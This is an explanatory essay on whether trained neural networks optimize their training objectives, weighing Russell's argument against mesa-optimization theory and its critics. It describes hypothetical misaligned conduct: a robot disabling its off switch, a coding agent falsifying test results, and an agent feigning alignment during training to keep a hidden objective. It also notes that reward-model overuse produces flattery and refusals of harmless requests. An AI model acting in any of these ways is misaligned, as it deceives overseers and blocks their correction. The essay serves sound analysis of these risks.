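# Do deep learning systems optimize their training objectives?

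## How networks are trained, and four meanings of "optimize"

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning behind today's chatbots, image generators and coding agents. Practitioners choose a neural network, which is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and a training objective, which is a quantity that measures how well the network does on examples. A training algorithm then repeatedly changes the numbers to improve that quantity, so practitioners do not write the rules for the system's answers themselves.

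Researchers disagree about whether the trained system optimizes this objective, and a well-known argument about the dangers of AI depends on the answer. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that AI is dangerous because its systems optimize fixed objectives that people cannot specify correctly. Critics reply that he confuses the quantity a training algorithm improves with the goals, if any, of the trained network. The way the field describes training makes this confusion easy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) notes that the most influential textbook on reinforcement learning describes the method as producing agents whose goal is to maximize reward, and that people in machine learning commonly assume the same of other kinds of training.

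### One step of training

The adjustable numbers in a network are its parameters, or weights. A modern language model has billions to trillions of them, but a network with a single parameter, w, is enough to show how training works.

Suppose the network multiplies its input by w. The input is 2, the right answer is 3, and w starts at 0.5, so the output is 1, which is 2 too low. The algorithm's job is to lower the loss, a number computed from this error. A common choice is the square of the error, here 4. The algorithm computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as w changes. For this loss it equals 2 × (output − answer) × input, or 2 × (−2) × 2 = −8. Because the gradient is negative, raising w will lower the loss, so the algorithm raises w by a small fraction of 8. If that fraction, called the learning rate, is 0.05, w becomes 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The network now outputs 1.8 for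 the same input, and the loss has dropped from 4 to 1.44.

This is gradient descent. In a real network, the algorithm computes the gradient for every parameter at once, averages over a batch of examples, and repeats the step many times. In the toy case, the network after the step is the function "0.9 times the input". The loss determined that number, but neither the loss nor the right answer appears in the function. The procedure does not put a representation of the network's own score into a real network either, although a network with a trillion parameters could be complicated enough to contain one.

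### The stages of training a language model

Developers train a language model in several stages, and each stage has its own signal.

In pretraining, the first stage, the network reads text from the web, books and code. Nathan Lambert, who has helped build several open language models, says in *Lecture 1* that this is often 5 to 50 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point in the text, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the loss is low when it gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. In an example from Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a large base model given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" continues with George W. Bush, followed by governors, senators and scraps of web-page data.

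Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss, but the text consists of example answers to questions and instructions. The network learns to reply to a prompt instead of just continuing it.

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The network produces an output, a grader gives it a score called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The policy is the network viewed as a rule that turns situations into actions. Lambert illustrates these terms with a thermostat. Its situation is the room temperature, its actions are turning the heater on or off, and its reward is positive when the room stays near the target temperature. One policy that scores well is "on below 70°F, otherwise off". This rule refers to temperature but not to reward. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the response.

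The grader can take several forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response a person would choose. The reward model gives each response a number, and a formula turns the difference between two numbers into a probability: a response that scores 1 point higher than its rival has about a 73% chance of winning the comparison. The language model then trains against these numbers, with a deduction:

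training objective = average reward − β × (distance from the earlier model)

The distance measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their values before this stage, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. So even in theory, the policy that scores best on this training objective is generally not the one that earns the most reward. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people like. Lambert lists wordy answers, flattery, and refusals of harmless requests as results of relying on the reward model too heavily in training.

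Developers can do without the reward model when a program can check the answer. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, describes the graders in this kind of training as unit tests, exact-match checks and similar programs. For open-ended work that a program can't check, another language model can act as the judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which the judge assesses each criterion in a rubric and a formula combines the verdicts into a single reward. Preference training also uses model judgements, and Lambert says that much of what is called human feedback now comes from AI.

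A current model usually passes through most of these stages. Models that reason at length before answering are trained heavily against automatic checks, but Lambert notes that their developers still use large amounts of human-feedback training. For DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model of 2025, reinforcement learning took about 5% as much computing time as pretraining, and that share has been growing across the field. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains in capability have come increasingly from the stages after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use. The order of the stages can also change. For example, *RLP* (2025) proposes adding a reward during pretraining itself.

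This makes the phrase "the system's objective" ambiguous, because a chatbot is trained on several conflicting objectives in succession. People often prefer an answer other than the most probable continuation of a web page, and the answer they prefer is sometimes wrong.

### What remains when training ends

After training, developers usually freeze the weights and serve the network to users. The network is then a fixed function that takes in a prompt and computes a response, which doesn't require computing a loss or a reward. However, a developer may also run a reward model to pick the best of several answers, and some systems keep learning in use.

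Researchers agree on this much. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, observe that once training ends, the network's output no longer depends on the training objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which argues that training for reward can produce dangerous agents, also describes the reward function as part of training, where it guides a kind of search through possible policies.

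However, the absence of a reward during use does not settle the dispute, because a network could form an internal stand-in for reward during training and keep acting on it after the real reward is gone. People similarly sometimes work for a prize that nobody is going to award. Whether this happens in a network depends on what training leaves in the weights.

### Four claims in one sentence

"The system optimizes its objective" can make any of four claims:

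1. Training moved the parameters toward a better score on the objective.
2. The finished network attains the best possible score.
3. The network behaves as if it wanted a high score, in new situations as well as familiar ones.
4. The network represents the score, or some other goal, and chooses its actions by it.

Suppose we train a coding agent, a language model that edits software. After each attempt, a program runs a set of tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. Training raises the share of successful attempts from 20% to 70%.

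The claim about improvement is then true. It is about the past, and a developer can check it on a chart. But it holds only for the reward as the grader computed it. Verma reports a run in which reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy, which the reward was supposed to measure, fell.

The claim about the best possible score is false, since 30% of attempts still fail. Maier and colleagues call it the Objective Satisfaction Assumption and argue that it is almost surely false of every real network. They split the gap between the trained network and the best conceivable one into three parts:

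gap = approximation error + estimation error + optimization error

For the coding agent, approximation error means that no setting of this network's weights would solve every programming task. Estimation error arises because the training tasks are a limited sample of the tasks that programmers will bring, and the network that does best on the sample is not the one that would do best on all of them. Optimization error arises because the algorithm stopped before it found the best weights for the sample. The argument is sound, but it has limited bearing on the dispute, because falling short of the maximum is not evidence that an agent isn't aiming for it. A chess player who loses half her games is still trying to win them. A network could also reach the maximum on easy tasks without aiming for anything.

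Whether a system behaves as if it wanted the score depends on its choices. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses to get reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Suppose the coding agent finds that it can edit the file where the test program records its results. It is a reward optimizer if it reliably writes "passed" in the file and leaves the bug alone, when it could have fixed the bug without being rewarded. Turner's definition does not require the agent to represent reward internally, since a set of habits could produce the same choices.

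The last claim is about the system's internal computation. Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer only if it searches among options for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it, and they stress that behaviour alone does not establish this. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself does no searching. The coding agent would count as an optimizer in this sense if it drafted several patches, predicted the test results for each and kept the most promising. It would also count if it compared the patches by how well they served the user, though its goal would then be something other than the score.

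The claim about improvement could be true of an agent even if the other three were false. Suppose training has given the coding agent a large stock of repairs, such as which edit fixes a certain error message or which bound a certain kind of loop needs. The stock grew because each useful repair raised the reward, and the success rate rose with it to 70%, well short of the best possible. On a project where one of the tests is mistaken, the agent makes the edit its stock supplies. The code is correct but the test fails, and the agent stops there, even though it has access to the results file. No part of it estimates a score or compares actions. Real agents may be quite different, but gradient descent does not rule this one out, so an improvement in score during training cannot by itself establish any of the other three claims.

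If a user types "make all the tests pass", an agent that goes to great lengths to get a passing result may be following that instruction, whatever its training rewarded. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore distinguishes between the criterion used in training, the instruction given in use, and the objective that best describes what the system does.

### Why new situations matter

Hubinger and colleagues give a small example of why these possibilities are hard to tell apart. An agent learns to navigate mazes and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training is red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things will take the same paths and collect the same reward, so nobody watching them during training could tell which is which. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the first agent would go to a door and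 the second to a red object.

A change like this between the situations in training and those in use is called a distribution shift. Without one, we can't tell from behaviour which of the rival accounts is right. Turner's explanation is that a process that selects for reward selects just as strongly for whatever always comes with reward, such as reaching a door or reaching something red. As long as the tests pass exactly when the code works, a coding agent can earn the same rewards whether it works toward passing tests, works toward sound software or merely applies its repairs. If some tests let broken code through, however, gradient descent will favour the agent that exploits them. But training can't distinguish between other pairs of goals, such as passing the tests and having a pass on record, if the two always coincide in the training data.

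Researchers can also look inside a network for a representation of a goal. To show that the representation works as a goal, they still have to change it or the situation and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

A trained network's learned goal is the outcome, if any, that its behaviour works toward, both in familiar situations and in ones unlike training. Does training tend to produce networks whose learned goal is the training objective, networks with some other goal, or networks with none? And if the learned goal often differs from the training objective, how much of Russell's argument still holds?

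## Russell's case that AI systems optimize the objectives they are given

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) challenges the definition of intelligence that AI researchers adopted when the field began in the 1940s and 1950s. He traces it to Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and not about ends. Economists later made the idea mathematical when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent with suitably consistent preferences acts as though it were maximizing the expected value of some numerical score for outcomes. AI researchers applied this to machines and defined a machine as intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. Russell calls the resulting way of building AI the standard model, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine finds a way to achieve it.

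The objective takes different forms in different branches of the field. A route planner gets a destination and a quantity to minimize, such as driving time. A reinforcement learning system gets a reward function and a discount factor, a number that makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. The system is supposed to learn the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

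### The argument

Russell put the case to general readers in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and has repeated it in articles and talks. It has four premises:

1. AI systems optimize a fixed objective that people specify.
2. That objective will leave out things people care about.
3. A capable optimizer will push what the objective leaves out to extreme values.
4. A capable optimizer will resist correction, because it would score lower if someone switched it off.

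Incomplete objectives are an old problem. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and didn't make an exception for his food or his daughter. In Go the objective can be complete, because only winning matters, but in medical treatment, patients, families, doctors and insurers all have preferences that nobody has written down. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society to achieve its goals would understand the trouble it was causing. Russell replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article drawn from the book, that the machine may well understand the trouble but has no reason to avoid it if its objective doesn't account for it.

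The premise about extreme values is mathematical. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) says that when a system optimizes a function of many variables and the objective depends on only some of them, it will often set the others to extremes. Suppose a system divides 100 units of water between farms and a river, and its objective is the size of the harvest. If every extra unit helps the crops a little, the plan with the largest harvest sends all 100 to the farms, and the river runs dry. If the designers had scored each plan by √(farm water) + √(river water), the highest-scoring split would have been 50 and 50.

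The word "often" is needed because leaving something out of the objective does not always harm it. The river suffers because it competes with the farms for water. The objective also leaves out the colour of the pump house, but painting it would not improve the harvest, so the system has no reason to change it. The damage also depends on how capable the optimizer is. Russell writes in his slides, "The better the AI, the worse the outcome!" A system that could move only five units of water from the present split would do little harm.

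The premise about correction follows from similar arithmetic. Suppose a robot scores 1 if it delivers a cup of coffee and 0 if it doesn't, and it estimates a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If nothing else can go wrong, leaving the switch alone has an expected score of 0.9 and disabling it has an expected score of 1. The robot will disable the switch unless doing so carries a penalty of more than 0.1. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has said that AI systems will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell answers that they don't need the instinct, because staying on helps achieve nearly any objective. He made the same point about acquiring physical and computational resources in a 2014 passage that AI Impacts quotes in *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*.

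This reasoning assumes that the machine's objective is fixed. A robot that was unsure what people wanted could take someone reaching for its off switch as evidence that it was doing something wrong, and Russell proposes building machines with that uncertainty. The reasoning also assumes that the machine can represent its switch, predict what will happen if someone uses it, and compare its options by their expected scores. Some AI systems do compare options this way.

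### Systems that search by an explicit objective

A navigation program uses a map to calculate the travel times of possible routes and returns the quickest. If the driver asks for the shortest route instead, the answer changes immediately, because the program uses the objective to compare routes every time it plans.

Optimal controllers work in the same way. One for a house might minimize a weighted sum of energy use and the gap between the room's temperature and 70°F. Every few minutes, it simulates several heating schedules for the next hour and starts the one with the lowest total. If the owner triples the weight on energy, the controller lets the house cool. The thermostat rule described earlier, "on below 70°F, otherwise off", might keep the house just as comfortable, but it contains no objective to change, so it would go on heating as before.

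Russell puts game programs in the same category, including Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Ke Jie in 2017. These programs can't follow every line of play to the end. Go, for example, has about 10<sup>170</sup> positions. In a 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, Russell says one way around this is to look a short distance ahead and guess the rest.

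AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, does this with a neural network. For each position, the network produces a probability for each move, which indicates the moves worth examining, and a value, which estimates who will win. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many lines of play, favouring moves that have led to high values and promising moves it has seldom tried. When a line reaches a new position, the program takes the network's value for it, or the actual result if the game is over, and averages it into the running value of each move that led there. It then plays the move it has explored most. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, searches without the rules of the game, using a network that learns to predict the rewards and values that would follow a series of moves.

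Russell's premise that AI systems optimize a specified objective is true of the route planner and the controller. It is only nearly true of AlphaZero, because AlphaZero mostly searches for positions that its network rates highly. If the network overrates some kind of position, the search will favor it, even though the designers specified only winning as the objective.

If we remove the search from AlphaZero and always play the move to which its network gives the highest probability, the result is still a strong player, because training has adjusted those probabilities toward the moves that the search chose. But the procedure no longer compares outcomes. A policy network trained by reinforcement learning also works this way when it acts, unless developers add a search around it. The network might carry out something like a search within its layers, but researchers would have to look for that,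 because it does not follow from how the network was made.

### Two readings of the first premise

"AI systems optimize a fixed objective that people specify" could describe how researchers design the systems or what the finished systems optimize for.

Russell's claim is hard to dispute as a description of how AI systems are designed. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed *Human Compatible* in his *Alignment Newsletter*, accepts it. He describes the vast majority of work in AI and related fields as assuming a definite, known objective, such as a reward function in reinforcement learning, a goal criterion in search, or an expected loss in statistics. The claim can hold even if hardly anyone defends the standard model as the right way to think about AI. Researchers have to specify a task before they can test an algorithm or compare it with a rival, so the model became standard without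 anyone having to argue for it. There are exceptions. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell points to researchers in human-robot interaction, whose robots have to work out what a person is trying to do.

Russell also makes the stronger claim about finished systems. He writes that the objectives of the machines he fears will be "ones that we ourselves have inserted", so there is no need to imagine a machine that spontaneously generates its own. Developers do insert an objective into a route planner, but they don't insert one into a trained network. They score the network's outputs and adjust its weights, and what the weights then contain is an open question. The definition of intelligence that Russell criticizes refers to the machine's actions achieving "its objectives", which makes it easy to assume that a machine built for an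 objective must also have that objective.

Russell may give the step little attention partly because he expected a different kind of AI. In 2022 he thought it likely that, over the coming decade, the field would move away from training one large network to do everything and back toward systems made of separate parts with well-defined meanings, based on logic and probability. Developers of such a system could identify where its objective is stored. Shah sees the same expectation in Russell's book. He says that the inner alignment problem, which is the risk that a network's learned goal differs from its training objective, arises only for agents produced by learning algorithms, and he suspects that it would not apply to AI as Russell expects it to develop. The field has not moved in that direction so far, and the most capable systems of 2026 still have large trained networks at their core.

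### "Just an optimizer of that objective"

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Russell says that two of the most popular kinds of reinforcement learning agent, Q-learning agents and policy-search agents, "don't even have a representation of the objective at all". The reward signal comes from the training process. He nevertheless describes the machine as "just an optimizer of that objective".

The remark about representation fits policy search better than Q-learning. A Q-learning agent estimates the total future reward that would follow each available action and normally takes the action with the highest estimate, though it does not contain the rule that generates the reward. In policy search, training directly adjusts the rule that maps situations to actions, and the agent may contain no prediction of reward. If developers changed the reward after training, neither agent would behave differently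 until they retrained it.

If the agent has no representation of the objective, it can be called an optimizer only in a weaker sense. For Russell's argument to work, that sense must be that the agent will behave as if it wanted a high score, even in situations unlike training, and a rising score during training doesn't establish that.

The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, compares such an agent to his coffee grinder, which doesn't wonder whether it wants to make coffee. Russell agrees and says the same is true of all machines and all humans. But a coffee grinder does nothing to stop its owner from unplugging it. The off-switch argument was about a machine that works out that it would score lower if someone turned it off. An agent with no representation of its objective might still learn to block a switch. If it lost reward each time people switched it off during training, the algorithm would strengthen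 any action that happened to prevent the shutdown. However, this habit would be suited to that switch and might not carry over to a different switch or to a spoken order to stop.

Russell's 2019 article refers to "reinforcement learning systems and other kinds of reward optimizers", which is similarly ambiguous. His evidence is that the algorithms are completely general and accept any reward signal. This is true, and it means developers can train a network for nearly any objective, good or bad. But this fact about the algorithms can't establish that a trained agent is a reward optimizer in Turner's narrower sense.

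Some of Russell's examples don't depend on what the finished system is trying to do. He argues that social media algorithms have learned to get more clicks by changing what their users prefer. A recommender that always shows the post with the highest predicted chance of a click does optimize explicitly, but only for the next click, whereas changing someone's tastes increases clicks over months. A system trained on clicks over that longer period could learn to change tastes without predicting anything about them, because posts that happened to make users easier to please would lead to more reward, and training would make such posts more common. This would be no better for users than if the system had intended it. It is uncertain how much of this has happened. In its summary of the book, 80,000 Hours says only that these algorithms may already have done a lot of damage.

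### Reward as a source of abilities

Some prominent reinforcement learning researchers expect the standard model to achieve much more. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh et al., 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities, including perception, language, social intelligence and imitation, "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". It suggests that a single reward could produce all of these abilities, whereas others had assumed that each needs its own problem and training signal. To keep a kitchen clean, for example, a robot has to recognize dirty dishes, remember where they go and perhaps persuade a child to make less mess. If the robot is rewarded for cleanliness and learns well enough from trial and error, it should acquire these abilities because each helps it keep the kitchen clean.

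The argument for this hypothesis is conceptual, not experimental. If the hypothesis is correct, Russell's warning becomes more pressing, because developers could get very general abilities by maximizing a single number, which may be the wrong one.

But the hypothesis explains why abilities would appear without settling what goal, if any, the trained network pursues. As with the coding agent, the same skills could serve different goals or come from habits alone. Silver and colleagues also have in mind agents that keep learning from experience. If a habit starts to reduce such an agent's reward, the learning algorithm will tend to remove it, so it is reasonable to say that the network and algorithm together optimize reward. This reasoning doesn't apply to a network with frozen weights.

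### What critics deny

Critics of Russell's argument can accept that developers choose a training objective, that it will be incomplete, and that strong optimization of an incomplete objective is dangerous. They can also accept that a machine which chose its actions by their expected score would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off. But they deny that a trained network optimizes its training objective by choosing actions this way. They therefore accept Russell's first premise only as a claim about how AI systems are designed.

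The distinction between the objective researchers specify and the objective a machine pursues matters because Russell's argument uses both. The evidence for his first premise is about how researchers set up their problems, while his premise about resisting correction is about how a machine decides what to do. For a navigation program with a stored objective, the two objectives are the same, because the program plans with the objective its designers wrote. For a trained network, Russell needs the further premise that training a network for an objective reliably produces a network that pursues it.

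## The view that a trained network may have an objective of its own

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training could produce a network that competently pursues an objective of its own, which may differ from the one developers used in training.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes what a system was optimized to do from what the system itself optimizes. The paper's example of a bottle cap optimizes nothing. We could describe the cap as perfectly maximizing an objective that gives 1 for whatever it in fact does and 0 for anything else, but we would learn nothing about the cap from this description. A network that made plans would be different, because a search would have produced it and it would then carry out a search of its own.

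The paper calls the learning algorithm, usually gradient descent, the base optimizer, and it calls the training objective the base objective. If the trained network itself runs a search guided by an objective represented inside it, the network is a mesa-optimizer and that internal objective is its mesa-objective. The prefix "mesa", from a Greek word for "below", is meant as the opposite of "meta". The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to an agent inside it.

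In the simplest case, where the network plans perfectly, two selections take place:

- training selects the weights whose behaviour scores highest on the base objective
- the network selects the behaviour that scores highest on its mesa-objective

Training therefore affects the mesa-objective only through behaviour. If two mesa-objectives lead to the same behaviour throughout training, they earn the same score.

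Developers then have to make the training objective match what they want (outer alignment, the subject of Russell's warnings) and make the mesa-objective match the training objective (inner alignment). Suppose developers want a clean house and reward a robot when its camera sees no dust. If the robot throws a sheet over the dust, outer alignment has failed, because the robot earns the reward without cleaning the house. If dust always gathered in one corner during training, and the robot now plans how to keep that corner polished while its camera sees dust piling up elsewhere, inner alignment has failed.

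### When training might produce a search

Hubinger and colleagues don't claim that every network searches. A network can play tic-tac-toe perfectly by following a few simple rules, without looking ahead. Chess has far too many positions for a few simple rules to cover. AlphaZero's designers wrote its search by hand, but Hubinger and colleagues suspect that an ordinary network, trained to play chess well on a realistic amount of computing power, would have to learn something like a search of its own.

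They use a simple model to explain why varied tasks favour search. It measures the work of choosing in bits, where each bit halves the remaining options. Training has P bits to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend them on habits, in which case it has to divide them among the N kinds. Or it can spend f(x) of them on building a search, which then contributes x bits in whatever situation comes up:

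bits per situation = (P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 10,000 and, purely for illustration, a search of x bits costs x² to build. The best division then depends on N:

| Kinds of situation (N) | Bits from search (x) | Bits from habits | Total per situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

With 1,000 kinds of situation, habits alone would supply only 10 bits for each situation, so all the effort goes into search. The paper calls this a toy model with questionable assumptions, one of which is that the situations have nothing in common. In practice, a habit learned in one situation often helps in another, so habits should do better than the formula implies.

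Gradient descent also tends to favour simple functions, which could lead networks to learn search. Directions through one long maze can take longer to write down than a general method for solving mazes, so a network trained on a single maze could in theory learn to solve all of them. Tasks that involve people may also encourage search, because a network that can model someone else's planning might use the same mechanism to make its own plans. Memory helps too, because it lets a network store intermediate results and search for longer. Language models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer have this kind of memory.

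Other features of training make a network less likely to learn to search. Gradient descent moves in small steps and mostly keeps changes that help immediately, but part of a search algorithm may not help at all, so training might never produce a complete one. A penalty on computing time favours heuristics over search. If developers build a search into the system, there is also less need for the network to learn one. "Risks from Learned Optimization" suggested that most networks of 2019 were probably collections of heuristics. Experiments are needed to find out whether later networks search.

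### How the two objectives can differ

Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the training objective on the training data but not everywhere else. The agent that learned to head for red things instead of doors is an example. They distinguish several kinds of pseudo-alignment and illustrate them mainly with cleaning robots.

In proxy alignment, the robot pursues something that was correlated with cleaning during training. One robot's objective might be to sweep a dusty floor as many times as possible. It cleans the floor as a side effect of sweeping, so it scores well until it gets the chance to scatter the dust and sweep it up again. Another robot's objective might be to collect as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors as a means to that objective because they were the easiest source of dust in training, but in a house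 with potted plants it may vacuum up the soil instead.

In approximate alignment, the network's objective is as close to the right one as the network can represent. For example, a robot might store a rough standard of cleanliness that works for carpets but not for marble.

In suboptimality alignment, a system has the wrong objective but behaves as intended because of a mistake. For example, a robot whose objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence might clean because its model of the world wrongly treats the dirt it removes as destroyed. If it learns that the dirt only goes to a landfill, it will stop cleaning, so a more accurate model makes the robot less useful.

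The paper gives several reasons to expect such mismatches. Training may not distinguish the intended objective from other objectives, as with the red doors. Proxies can also save computation. Because children dislike pain, they don't have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers their chance of reproducing twenty years later, as they would if people cared only about spreading their genes.

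Developers could try to rule out each wrong objective by including a situation in training where pursuing it lowers the score. But if complicated objectives are harder for training to reach, developers have to rule out more simple alternatives as the intended objective gets more complicated. The paper estimates that the difficulty grows exponentially with the length of the intended objective's description.

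In deceptive alignment, a network does well in training only as a means to an objective of its own. In the paper's example, an agent crosses a small grid five times, and training can change it only after the first two runs. Training rewards reaching corner A, but the agent's objective is to reach corner B in as many of the five runs as possible. If it goes to B on the first run, training will replace its objective and it will reach B only once. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its objective and can go to B on the remaining three runs. The agent can reason this way only if its objective extends beyond the next change to its weights, it has some model of what training selects for, and it expects the threat of modification to end. Further training may not remove the objective, because the agent already behaves as training requires.

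### What this changes in Russell's argument

Hubinger and colleagues share Russell's picture of a machine that pursues a fixed objective, but they deny that people specified that objective. Russell's reasoning about extreme outcomes and off switches still applies to a mesa-optimizer, because the reasoning holds for any objective. A capable robot that collects dust will collect less if someone switches it off, so it has the same reason to disable the switch as a robot that fetches coffee.

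However, the remedies are harder to apply to a trained network. Developers can't read a network's objective in its code, as they can with a route planner. Even a perfect training objective would leave the inner alignment problem unsolved. Russell proposes making machines uncertain about what people want. A designer can write that uncertainty into a planning program, but a network would have to learn it in training, and might learn something that only resembles it.

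The mesa-optimizer argument also requires the network to have learned to search, whereas Russell could take search for granted in systems with a built-in planner.

### The analogy with evolution

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate their view with evolution, an optimization process that produced optimizers with different objectives. Roughly, natural selection favours organisms that pass on more copies of their genes, including through relatives. Most organisms, such as plants, follow rules that selection has tuned. Humans also plan, but usually not to spread their genes. They pursue food, company and many other things, and some decide not to have children.

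The authors warn that the analogy won't withstand intense scrutiny and offer it mainly to explain the idea, though also "to some extent" as an existence proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI built with present methods would kill everyone, rely on it more heavily to support their claim that such AI would have preferences very different from ours. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that their case rests on extended metaphor instead of evidence.

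Turner considers the analogy with evolution loose. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (Turner, 2022), he says that learning within a single human life is far more relevant. Evolution works on genomes, which only indirectly shape what a brain learns, whereas gradient descent adjusts the network itself. The brain's reward circuitry is more like gradient descent because it reinforces whatever a person was thinking and doing when the reward came.

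Quintin Pope, an AI researcher whose ideas contributed to Turner's essay, makes a related point in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He describes a generation of animals that performs billions of steps of learning and then dies, losing everything it learned, while selection only slightly shifts the balance of traits. A network under training keeps its changed weights from one step to the next. Pope is arguing against the prediction that AI will make a sudden leap in ability, as humans did, but the difference also weakens the analogy between evolution and training when it is applied to goals.

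Hubinger and colleagues themselves point out another difference: early humans couldn't learn from their senses that DNA existed, so the goal of spreading it would have had to be built in from birth. A language model, by contrast, can read about how developers train such models. This might help the model adopt the training objective as its goal, but it also gives the model the knowledge that deceptive alignment requires.

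Defenders of the analogy reply that its critics hold it to too strict a standard. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that dismissing every precedent whose mechanism we understand and which doesn't apply directly to AI would mean dismissing most or almost all arguments from precedent. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls part of Pope's account of evolutionary history misleading. One rejoinder to Mowshowitz is that a precedent provides no evidence if its causes are entirely different, however similar the two cases look.

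As a single example, the analogy can show that a mismatch is possible but not how often gradient descent produces one. Turner's preferred comparison doesn't suggest that learners adopt the training signal as their goal either. In his example, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't trying to activate his brain's reward circuitry, even though past rewards helped form his loyalty. Turner admits that the evidence is somewhat muddied, because people come to find rewarding the things that have accompanied reward in the past. But he and Hubinger's group both expect the learner to end up with aims other than the signal that shaped it. Turner doesn't regard this as a failure, because he thinks it is how people acquire good values.

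### Whether a network has a place for a goal

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) argues against the idea of an internal objective. It describes a common picture of AI in which one part of the system, a "goal slot", holds the goal and another part works out how to achieve it, so changing what is in the slot would immediately redirect all the system's abilities. Belrose and Pope think that networks instead learn many habits, each triggered by certain contexts, and that a goal is just our way of summarizing the resulting behaviour.

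One of their reasons is that a network with a goal slot would have to be ready for any goal, which means storing knowledge that is useless for its present one. For example, a network trained only to win at chess gains nothing from knowing how to compose beautiful chess problems.

Belrose and Pope also argue that even an explicit internal objective may not describe what the system does. In their example, a hospital's planning program uses a language model to generate many possible operation plans, uses a classifier to estimate the chance that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They expect that if the program considers enough plans, it will find ones that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than the cunning plan we might expect, such as blackmailing the administrators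 into cancelling all surgery.

This example does more to counter fears of cunning than fears of a wrong objective. The patients still go without surgery because the program optimized an imperfect score, which is close to what Russell warns about. Hubinger and colleagues also concede that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective. Much of their concern applies even if a network has no explicit representation of a goal. In a maze with blue doors, an agent that heads for red things will miss the doors whether it represents redness as a goal or only has a habit of approaching red. Belrose and Pope agree that different goals must lead to different behaviour in some possible situation, and they call it a major open question which learned patterns will prevail in unfamiliar situations.

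The essay mainly disputes the counting argument, according to which wrong goals are likely because there are so many of them. Hubinger and colleagues reason this way when they say that most mesa-optimizers that do well in training will be pseudo-aligned. Belrose and Pope reply with a case in which similar reasoning fails. Researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible additions of two four-digit numbers. Of the functions that fit those 992 examples, far more get most other sums wrong than get them right, yet networks do learn to add.

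In the discussion that followed, Hubinger and another alignment researcher, John Wentworth, defended a corrected version of the argument that gives more weight to simpler possibilities. This version correctly predicts that a network will learn addition, because addition is simpler than nearly all the alternatives. It doesn't establish whether developers' intended goal is also simpler than its alternatives. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) includes a similar qualification in its definition, which says that the more numerous outcome is likelier only if there is no strong reason to expect the other.

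Belrose and Pope think there is perhaps a 0.1% chance or less that future AI will spontaneously develop deceptive alignment, which they call scheming. Their reply to the counting argument removes one reason for a high estimate, but it can't by itself justify an estimate that low.

### Whether the training objective has to express the goal

Turner has a different objection. Dividing alignment into outer and inner problems suggests finding a training objective that would be safe to maximize, then training a network to maximize exactly that. He argues that both steps are extremely hard and that neither is necessary. To get a dog to stand on its hind legs, a trainer may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, even though he doesn't value lifted paws for their own sake. Turner compares the loss to a chisel. It doesn't have to describe the result the trainer wants, just as a chisel doesn't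 have to look like the statue.

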